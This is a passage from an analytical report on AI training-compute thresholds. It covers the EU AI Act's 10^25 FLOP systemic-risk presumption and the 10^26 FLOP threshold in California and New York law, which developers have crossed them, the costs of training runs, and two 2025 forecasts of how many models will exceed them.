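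No company can spend everything on its final run, though. If Safe Superintelligence followed OpenAI's proportions and spent a tenth of its $2 billion on the final run, it could afford about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at the lower price and 1.3 × 10^26 at the higher one. The second figure is at the moving threshold for a frontier run, so the company could have paid for one, but it isn't known to have done so.

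Reflection has gone further by renting computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month, which at Google's price would cover about 46,000 H100e. In 95 days, those chips could perform 3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the moving threshold, though Reflection isn't known to have done a training run of that size either.

In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to provide computing power to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, in return for an option to buy the company for $60 billion in shares. SpaceX wanted Cursor's records of how programmers work, which it could use to train Grok. It has since bought Anysphere, so the deal strengthened an existing frontier developer rather than adding a new one.

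### Whether others could follow

xAI had advantages that few founders could reproduce. Musk already controlled X and SpaceX, and could raise billions for a company with hardly any revenue. The timing mattered just as much. In 2024, a newcomer could match the largest system in the world for $6 billion and fit it into an empty factory. A company that wanted to own a system of the leading size in 2026 would need about six times as much money and would have to start a year or more ahead. Among companies outside the five, Microsoft and Amazon could do this easily, but a start-up without a very rich backer could not.

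Renting chips makes entry easier for a follower. At $4.50 an hour each, 200,000 H100e cost $7.9 billion a year, not much more than xAI spent on Colossus in 2024, and would be enough for one record-sized run. But the follower would own no chips at the end of the year, and would have to rent more than three times as many the next year to keep up with the record. A frontier run at one tenth of the record would need only 20,000 H100e for 95 days, at a cost of about $200 million, which plenty of companies could raise.

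So far, established developers have taken most of the computing power SpaceX has available to rent out. Under the original terms, Anthropic and Google together pay $2.17 billion a month, while Reflection, the only newcomer of the three, pays $150 million, or about 6% of the total.

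## Who has crossed the European Union's 10^25 FLOP threshold

By mid-2025, about a dozen developers in four countries had trained a model with 10^25 FLOP or more. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than that amount poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its developer. Only three developers had reached that threshold when legislators chose it in late 2023. It is now less than 1% of the central estimate for the largest training run of 2026.

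### What happens above the threshold

The rule covers only general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather doesn't qualify, however large its training run. Systemic risk is the risk of widespread harm in the EU, for example to public health or security, that is specific to the most advanced models.

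The duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market, wherever it is based. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate the total before pretraining starts, so the notification may come months before the model exists. The provider must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Developers that release their models openly are exempt from some of the Act's other rules, but not from these.

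A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission, by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. The provider has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission says that it will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, and that the standard for "most advanced" will rise as models improve. The provider of a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a much better case in 2026 than in 2023. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

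These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Commission couldn't enforce the rules until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it has been able to demand documents, access models for testing, order changes, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

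The Commission doesn't appear to have moved the threshold. It must do so when technological progress makes a change necessary, and it can act without new legislation. The news service MLex reported in 2025 that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year, but Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the amendments that took effect in July, which mainly gave companies more time to comply with separate rules on high-risk AI systems.

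### Twelve developers in four countries

Epoch AI keeps the most complete public list of models at this scale. The latest available version dates from mid-2025 and contains 33 models. The table groups them by developer and gives each developer's largest model among those whose training compute Epoch AI estimated.

| Developer | Country | Models | Largest with an estimate | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
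| OpenAI | United States | 8 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Google | United States | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| xAI | United States | 2 | Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Meta | United States | 2 | Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | Inflection-2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.8 × 10^25 |
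| Z.ai | China | 2 | GLM-4-Plus | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | Metabrain | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Seven American developers made 26 of the models, and three Chinese developers made four. The other three come from Mistral, the only European developer on the list, and from Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state-controlled oil company.

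Three of the developers on the list, Aramco, Huawei and Inflection, may not have crossed the threshold, and without them the count would be nine. Epoch AI estimated the compute for Aramco's Metabrain from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, but it has low confidence in the result, and the model would fall below the threshold if the estimate were just 10% too high. Huawei's only model is equally close to the threshold. Inflection reported exactly 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, while the law applies only above that number. The company said that its next model, Inflection-2.5, took 40% as much compute as GPT-4, so its total would be about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI still lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 because it outperforms Inflection-2.

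The true number could also be higher. Epoch AI searched exhaustively only among developers known to have enough hardware, and it names another 22 models that it thinks are probably below 10^25 FLOP but could be above it. The list is more than a year old and doesn't include Grok 4, which used about 50 times the threshold, or Reflection's Beam, which may have crossed it during reinforcement learning. More Chinese developers may have crossed the threshold since.

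Some models on the list fall outside the EU's rules. A developer has to notify the Commission only about models it puts, or plans to put, on the EU market, and Meta never released Behemoth.

### How outsiders estimate undisclosed compute

Epoch AI uses the most direct evidence it can find for each model. It calculated the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) from the model's parameters and training data, and that of GPT-4 and Grok 2 from hardware and training time. For Mistral Large, it divided the known training cost by the rental prices of Scaleway, a French cloud company, to find how much chip time the money would buy.

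Some developers disclose none of this, so Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's test scores. For each test, it fits a curve showing how scores rise with compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score on each curve and takes the median. Because training methods improve over time, the curves include only models that perform at least as well for their compute as Meta's Llama 3 family. Epoch used this method for its GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GLM-4-Plus figures.

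Epoch AI measured the error in its estimates by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Even a smaller-than-average error can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it.

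An average error could also put Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the method estimates at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold. This would hardly change the count of developers, because Google has other models on the list. The errors go in both directions. For GPT-4.5, the estimate from test scores is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a third of the estimate based on OpenAI's hardware. Both are well above the European threshold, but only the hardware-based estimate exceeds 10^26.

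Epoch AI can't estimate every model's training compute from test scores. Reasoning models such as o1 do extra computing while they answer, which raises their scores without additional training. Epoch AI includes o1 and o3 because OpenAI probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. Video generators have no standard tests, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP to train. People preferred videos from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 to Movie Gen's, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI lists both models as speculative entries.

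Even providers, who know their own hardware and data, can't always be certain whether a model has crossed the threshold. The European Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a model estimated at between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of the threshold. Six of the 33 models are in this range.

The legal total can also differ from Epoch AI's. Providers must count the computing used to generate private training data, including data they throw away. Failed experiments don't count, nor does the computing used to train a larger model whose answers are then used to train a smaller one. A company could therefore use a very large model to train a small one that is nearly as capable but stays below the threshold.

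These uncertainties make the rule hard to enforce near the threshold, because an outside estimate can't show that a provider should have notified the Commission. In November 2026, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including those about compute (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

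### Why there are more models than developers

The list has almost three times as many models as developers because a company that can train one model at this scale usually trains several. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed 19 of the 33 models.

The number of models also depends on when a new version counts as a separate model. Epoch AI leaves out fine-tuned versions, which developers make by training an existing model a little further, so the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B count once. But it lists o1 and o3 separately from GPT-4o. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as one model. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, the two would count as one model under the Commission's guidelines, and the legal count would be lower than Epoch AI's.

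A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the compute used to create the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the threshold for a new model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original amount, and the model is one with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Many companies could reach this lower limit, since it would take about 970 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, though the Commission thinks that few modifications are that large so far.

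### What the threshold selected in 2023 and what it selects now

By the end of 2023, developers had announced only four of the 33 models: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, still found few models at this scale the following spring. The threshold was then a fifth of the compute used in the largest training run on the list, so the models above it were close to the frontier. A fifth of the central estimate for 2026 would be 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 26 times the EU threshold.

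A training run at the threshold has become smaller relative to the largest run on record, but its cost hasn't fallen as much. When the threshold was new, the European Commission cited an estimate of tens of millions of euros for such a run. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

| Way of getting the chips | Cost of a 10^25 FLOP run |
|---|---|
| Renting at the 2024 price of $2 an hour | $14 million |
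| Renting at the $4.50 an hour Google pays SpaceX in 2026 | $31 million |
| The same, for a newcomer with 20% utilisation | $63 million |
| Owning chips that cost $35,000 each and last four years | $7 million, plus electricity and other running costs |

Experiments would add to these costs. A developer that paid $31 million for its final training run might spend $140–320 million on research computing in total, if the final run took up the same share of that spending as at OpenAI, MiniMax or Z.ai. That is too much for most start-ups, but hundreds of large companies could afford it.

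Chips are also much easier to find. A 100-day run needs 2,900 H100s, which was one in every 550 of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2023, but only about one in 11,000 of those sold by June 2026.

The EU's code of practice for these models is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote the safety rules, the strictest in the code, on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow them. The 12 developers on the mid-2025 list are already near the top of that range, and far more companies could now afford a training run above the threshold. The experts also cite forecasts of hundreds of models above the threshold within a few years.

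Proposed changes include raising the threshold, making it quicker to contest the presumption, or using criteria other than compute. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, includes a method that uses other criteria, combining a model's scores on several tests into a single measure of capability. This would catch a small but very capable model that the compute threshold misses. But before training a model, a developer can plan how much compute to use and can't know how the model will score, so a compute threshold is still useful for early notification.

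## Who has crossed, and who could cross, the 10^26 FLOP threshold in US law

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have almost certainly each trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's and New York's frontier AI laws, and Meta probably has too. Many more organisations could do so. At least seven companies own a large enough cluster, and hundreds could afford to rent the chips for one run, which costs about $175 million.

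### How the number entered US law

The threshold comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. At the time, GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that, and no known model had reached the threshold. The order also required reports on clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision. A developer could have trained a reportable model on a cluster too small to report, since 29,000 H100s can complete a 10^26 run in 100 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released the first model known to exceed the threshold.

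The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Commerce Department published that January, used the number for export controls. Companies would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights (learned parameters) of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department dropped the framework in May 2025, just before companies would have had to comply.

By then, state legislators had adopted the 10^26 FLOP threshold. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, finds that most state bills still use the order's threshold as their reference point. California's first attempt, SB 1047, combined the threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the bill also covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Governor Newsom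 vetoed the bill in 2024.

California's second attempt, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It kept the compute threshold but replaced the cost test with a test of the developer's revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed those changes in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the changes brought the act into line with California's law. In 2026, Illinois approved a similar bill, SB 315, which also requires outside evaluations.

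### What counts, and who is covered

The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, because the law does not adjust for precision.

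This law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. In 2026 this fixed threshold is close to the moving threshold, which is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP by the central estimate.

A frontier developer has heavier duties if it is a "large frontier developer", meaning it had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty under SB 53 | Any frontier developer | Only those with over $500 million in revenue |
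|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks | | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | | Yes |

Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million shortly before passing the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both the revenue and computing thresholds.

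The revenue test has probably made little difference so far, because all five frontier developers have revenue far above $500 million. A start-up such as Safe Superintelligence could train a model above the threshold and have only the lighter duties. A bank or carmaker would have all the duties from its first such model, because the law counts revenue from every source, including that of parent companies and subsidiaries.

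New York uses the same definitions, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The text published by the New York State Senate exempts academic research at the state's universities. It also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement every two years, and requires the state to publish a list of those that have filed. California has no such list, so New York's should become the first official list of companies above 10^26 FLOP. It will leave out developers with too little revenue to count as large and any that keep their models out of New York.

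The threshold could change. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The legislature would have to change the definition of a covered developer itself, whereas an earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general do so by regulation.

### Federal bills

No federal law now uses the 10^26 threshold. The Trump administration wants a light national framework that would override state AI laws, and in December 2025 it ordered a task force to be set up to challenge such laws in court. Earlier that year, Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI legislation.

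Members of Congress introduced two more relevant bills in July 2026, and neither appears to have passed by early December. The FRONTIER Act would set national rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, and stop states from passing new laws on the same subjects. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the training or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut their models down. It would cover systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing at current market prices. At $2.50 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $100 million buys about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over half the state threshold. That figure would rise as computing became cheaper. The bill also has a $500 million revenue test that counts only revenue from the AI technology itself. This might leave out Meta, which earns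 most of its money from advertising.

### Models known or thought to exceed 10^26 FLOP

The table lists the first models to cross the threshold and some that crossed it later. The last column is a judgement based on available estimates and each developer's hardware.

| Model | Developer | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Almost certainly |
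| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | OpenAI | 2 × 10^26 from hardware, 6.4 × 10^25 from test scores | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | Uncertain |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | Almost certainly |
| Claude Mythos and Fable 5 (2026) | Anthropic | None published | Very likely |
| Sol (2026) | OpenAI | None published | Very likely |
| Gemini models of 2026 | Google DeepMind | None published | Very likely |
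| Muse Spark (April 2026) | Meta | None published | Possibly |

Outsiders may know little about how much computing power was used to train a model such as Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI thinks it probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is between half and twice the threshold. Epoch AI labels this estimate "speculative" and bases it largely on comparisons with other models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

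For the 2026 models, the evidence comes from the developers' hardware and from competition between them. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would have used 1.7% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025, 1.8% of Google DeepMind's, 2.4% of Anthropic's and 2.9% of Meta's. It would be surprising if OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all kept their best models below the threshold for a year and a half after Grok 3. Meta is harder to judge because its largest disclosed run, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used about half that much compute, but it could easily have done a larger one since.

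Published counts are lower. CSIS reports that Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). CSIS concludes that in practice the California law would cover only xAI and OpenAI. Two developers is almost certainly too few, because Epoch AI's database can include only models about which enough is known to estimate their training compute, and developers now disclose very little.

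Brookings writes that no current model meets the threshold, and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs. If the gap were only two orders of magnitude, the largest runs would have used 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. Grok 3 and Grok 4 are strong evidence against the Brookings claim.

### Companies that say the law applies to them

Developers' statements add Anthropic to the two companies CSIS names. In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 and counted itself among the frontier developers the law covers. The framework from xAI (2025) states that it complies with the California act. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May, explaining how its practices align with the California law and the EU's code of practice. None of the three documents gives a FLOP figure, and a company can be covered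 once it has started a large run, even if it hasn't finished one.

The evidence for Google DeepMind and Meta is less direct. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that both companies, along with the other three, published or updated safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the company's update as a more rigorous version of its original framework. The law requires the companies it covers to publish such a framework, but other companies may publish one voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies, including Cohere, Magic and G42, none of which is known to have trained a model with close to 10^26 FLOP.

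The Future of Life Institute urges Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which lack a full framework, to publish one. California already requires this of every large frontier developer, so these four must fall below one of the law's two thresholds, be outside its reach or be breaking it. Mistral and Z.ai were probably below the compute threshold in mid-2025, judging by Epoch AI's estimates for their largest models.

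### The price of a run and the clusters that could hold it

The cost of renting the 70 million chip-hours for a run of 10^26 FLOP depends on the contract. Chips cost less per hour on a long lease than on demand. The median on-demand list price was $3.38 per chip-hour in August 2026, according to the price tracker GetDeploying.

| Price per H100-hour | Cost at 40% utilisation | Cost at 20% utilisation |
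|---|---|---|
| $2.00, typical of one-year contracts in 2024 | $140 million | $280 million |
| $2.50 | $175 million | $350 million |
| $3.38, median on-demand list price in August 2026 | $235 million | $475 million |
| $4.50, Google's price per H100e from SpaceX | $315 million | $630 million |

List prices apply to small orders, and few sellers have 29,000 connected chips available at once. The middle rows are therefore a guide to the cost, and a newcomer could not count on getting that many chips at those prices. Training partly in 8-bit arithmetic could cut the cost by about a third.

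The number of owners with a large enough cluster is harder to establish. Epoch AI's data and company disclosures identify at least seven such sites:

- SpaceX's Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 in Memphis
- Amazon's campuses in Indiana and Mississippi
- Microsoft's site in Arizona
- Meta's cluster of 100,000 H100s
- the Abilene site in Texas, where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips

These sites have five owners. Google and CoreWeave bring the total to seven, because each owns so many chips that it almost certainly has at least one cluster of this size. The Indiana campus alone, with about 700,000 H100e, could support 24 such runs at once.

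Seven is a minimum, because the public data have large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that its dataset of AI supercomputers covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. Its newer dataset of large data centres covers only about 60 sites.

Sales figures give a rough upper limit on the number of owners with a large enough cluster. Companies other than the five hyperscalers, SpaceX and CoreWeave owned about 4.6 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. That is enough for about 160 more owners with 29,000 each. Ownership is actually much less even, and many of the chips are in smaller clusters, so the total is more likely to be a few dozen.

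Some companies without large clusters of their own already rent enough computing power to cross the threshold. Reflection rents the equivalent of roughly 46,000 H100 GPUs from SpaceX, which could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 63 days.

| Test | Number of organisations |
|---|---|
| Have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP | 4, or 5 with Meta |
| Already use enough chips | At least 6 |
| Own a large enough cluster | At least 7, probably a few dozen |
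| Could afford to rent one | Hundreds |

These groups overlap, and the last one describes what each company could do alone. The 20 to 27 million H100e operating in mid-2026 could theoretically support 700 to 900 such runs at once, but most of those chips were already in use.

### Why so few have done it

A developer paying $175 million to rent computing for the final run would also have to pay for other research computing. If the final run took the same share of research computing as at OpenAI or MiniMax, the total would be between $0.8 billion and $1.8 billion. A few hundred of the world's largest companies could still afford that, but it would be a serious investment for nearly all of them. The staff are harder to get than the money, as Meta found with Behemoth.

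To reach 10^26 FLOP, a developer also needs enough data or a use for a very large model. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. Training compute in FLOP is about 6 × active parameters × tokens, so using 10^26 FLOP on the same data would require a model with about 700 billion active parameters, 30 times as many as Beam has. Such a model would be slow and expensive to serve. Keeping Beam's size would instead require about 700 trillion tokens.

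Even a developer with enough data may get more from spending its compute elsewhere, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Grok 4 had no clear lead over smaller rivals, although xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer.

Most companies that want their own model can avoid a large training run by starting from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI lists Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as available without restrictions. A bank could adapt such a model to its own documents using a tiny fraction of 10^26 FLOP.

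This choice also affects a company's legal position. Under both state laws, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. A company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore doesn't appear to become one unless it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. The EU rules are much stricter, since a company can become a provider by fine-tuning a model with a third of the original compute.

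### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data near the threshold

Including reinforcement learning in the total makes the threshold harder to evade, but it also makes the total harder to measure. A developer with good records could tell whether reinforcement learning had taken a model past 10^26 FLOP. As with Beam and the European threshold, an outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates might not be able to, because the total also depends on utilisation.

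It is also unclear whether some computing counts toward the threshold. During reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and often a second model grades them. The California law counts "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes generating the answers but less obviously includes grading them.

Compute used for later updates also counts, so a model can cross the threshold after its release. For example, a model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP would cross it on the second of two major updates that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP each.

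Synthetic data, meaning training material written by another model, is a larger gap. The EU guidelines count the computing used to generate it towards the new model's total, but the California law doesn't mention it. For a model of a given size, generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one. A model with 500 billion active parameters would need about 10^25 operations to write 10 trillion tokens, a tenth of the threshold. A model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP could therefore cross the threshold if regulators counted the computing used to generate its data.

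Distillation can open a wider gap between a model's legal compute total and its abilities because, as under the EU rules, a small model's total wouldn't include the compute used to train a large model whose answers it learned from. A developer that made both would still be covered because of the large model, but it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report on the small one. A competitor that collected the large model's answers through a paid service might not be covered at all. An earlier version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators removed that rule.

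These uncertainties hardly matter for the largest developers. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP is 13 times the threshold, and no plausible way of counting would bring it below 10^26. The uncertainties matter more for a company such as Reflection, whose next model might come close to the threshold, and for older models such as Claude Opus 4.

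## Two 2025 forecasts of model counts at fixed and moving thresholds

In spring 2025, two research teams forecast how many AI models would exceed legal compute thresholds. One predicted 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, and the other predicted about 30. The true number is probably between 5 and 21. Both teams expected the number of models trained with close to as much compute as the largest run to change much less, which is why some people want regulators to use a moving threshold.

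### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, work down from the total supply of computing power to the number of models. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which includes models that are, for example, highly cited, expensive to train or widely used. Their method has four steps:

1. Project the compute used for all AI work. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while Dean's AI 2027 forecast gave 3.4-fold. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, for a median of 4.1-fold (0.25 × 6.3 + 0.75 × 3.4).
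2. Assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, inference and other uses.
3. Choose the size of the year's largest run, then spread the training compute over smaller runs in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Runs within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90% of it, runs 10 to 100 times smaller get about 9%, and so on.
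4. Draw models at random from each size class until its compute runs out, and count those above each threshold.

They repeated this 1,000 times with different inputs to get a range of results.

The third step depends on the largest-model share, the part of a year's training compute that goes into that year's largest model. GPT-3 took 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022. If the largest run takes 50%, only one more run of that size is possible, so at most two developers can train at that scale. With a 5% share, up to twenty can. These are upper limits because they leave no compute for smaller models.

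The largest-model share is much higher than the 1–3% of the world's chips that a record run occupies, because most chips are used for something other than training a model for release. The limit of two developers is therefore less strict than it sounds, since a third could match the record by moving chips from inference to training. That would increase total training compute and lower the largest run's share of it.

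For 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning sampled the share from a range of 5% to 50%, with a median of about 16%. They favoured low values because they expected more developers to reach the largest scales, citing newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral. Of these three, only xAI is known to have done a training run close to the record since then.

The median forecast was 24 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028. The number above 10^25 FLOP would reach 165 by the end of 2028. But the number of new models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run would stay at 14 to 16 a year.

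### Why one count climbs and the other stays level

To illustrate the difference, suppose developers train ten models every year, each half the size of the next larger one, and the largest training run grows fourfold each year.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^26 | Total above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
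| 2 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.8 × 10^27 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 8 | 20 | 4 |

All ten models grow at the same rate, so two more pass the fixed threshold each year. The moving threshold also grows at that rate, so the same four models always stay above it.

The fourth column rises partly because it is a running total, while the last column counts each year separately. Kumar and Manning present their results the same way, which makes the contrast look larger than it is. Subtracting each year's median total from the next gives roughly 7, 17, 23 and 34 new models above 10^26 for 2025 to 2028. That is still a steep rise compared with the 14 to 16 in the last column, but less steep than the running total's rise to 81.

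In their forecast, the level count follows almost directly from the assumptions. Suppose developers spend 10^30 FLOP on training in a year, so that 9 × 10^29 goes to runs within a factor of ten of the largest. If the largest-model share is 50%, the largest run is 5 × 10^29 FLOP and a typical run in this class is about 1.6 × 10^29, which leaves room for five or six. If the share is 5%, a typical run is a tenth of that size and there is room for 56. In general,

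number of models near the largest run ≈ 0.9 ÷ (0.32 × largest-model share)

where 0.32 is the size of a typical run in the class relative to the largest. The total amount of compute cancels out. At the median share of 16%, the formula gives about 18 models, close to the forecast of 14 to 16. Kumar and Manning draw the share from the same range every year, so the count has no reason to rise or fall. If training became more concentrated or more widely spread, it would change.

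### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI published its forecast a month later. It has six inputs and starts from the largest training run and the number of models instead of total compute.

Three of the inputs determine the size of the largest training run. The most important is investment in its hardware, which rises from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion by 2030 in the median scenario. The others are the computing speed a dollar buys, which grows by about 30% a year, and the length of the run, which starts at 100 days and grows by about 13% a year.

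The other three inputs determine how many models there are and how large they are compared with the record. The number of notable models grows by 18% a year, to 162 in 2030. The number with more than a tenth of the record's compute grows by 11% a year, to 11 in 2030. The last input is the distribution of model sizes since 2010, which Epoch AI adjusts near the top to match this second number. Epoch AI then draws models from the adjusted distribution and counts those above each threshold.

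In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion and only one or two developers match it. In its aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 and many developers train near the frontier. Epoch AI lowered its original investment assumptions for the median and aggressive scenarios after finding that the models would need an implausible amount of electricity.

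The table shows both forecasts for models above 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, and Epoch AI's run from its conservative to its aggressive scenario.

| End of year | April forecast, Kumar and Manning | May forecast, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | |
| 2029 | | 235 (61–528) |

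The forecasts agree fairly well for 2026 despite using different methods, partly because they make similar assumptions about the share of training compute that goes to the largest model. In Epoch AI's median scenario, that share is about 20%, since all training together takes about five times as much compute as the largest run. Both forecasts use the same database, so they aren't independent evidence.

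Epoch AI is less confident than Kumar and Manning about how many models will be near the largest run, and its range for 2030 is 3 to 56. The historical trend is weak, and the lower figure is the median of past years. This uncertainty greatly affects the forecast for 10^26 FLOP in the first years but hardly affects it by 2030, when most models above that threshold will be far below the largest run.

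### The record at the end of 2026

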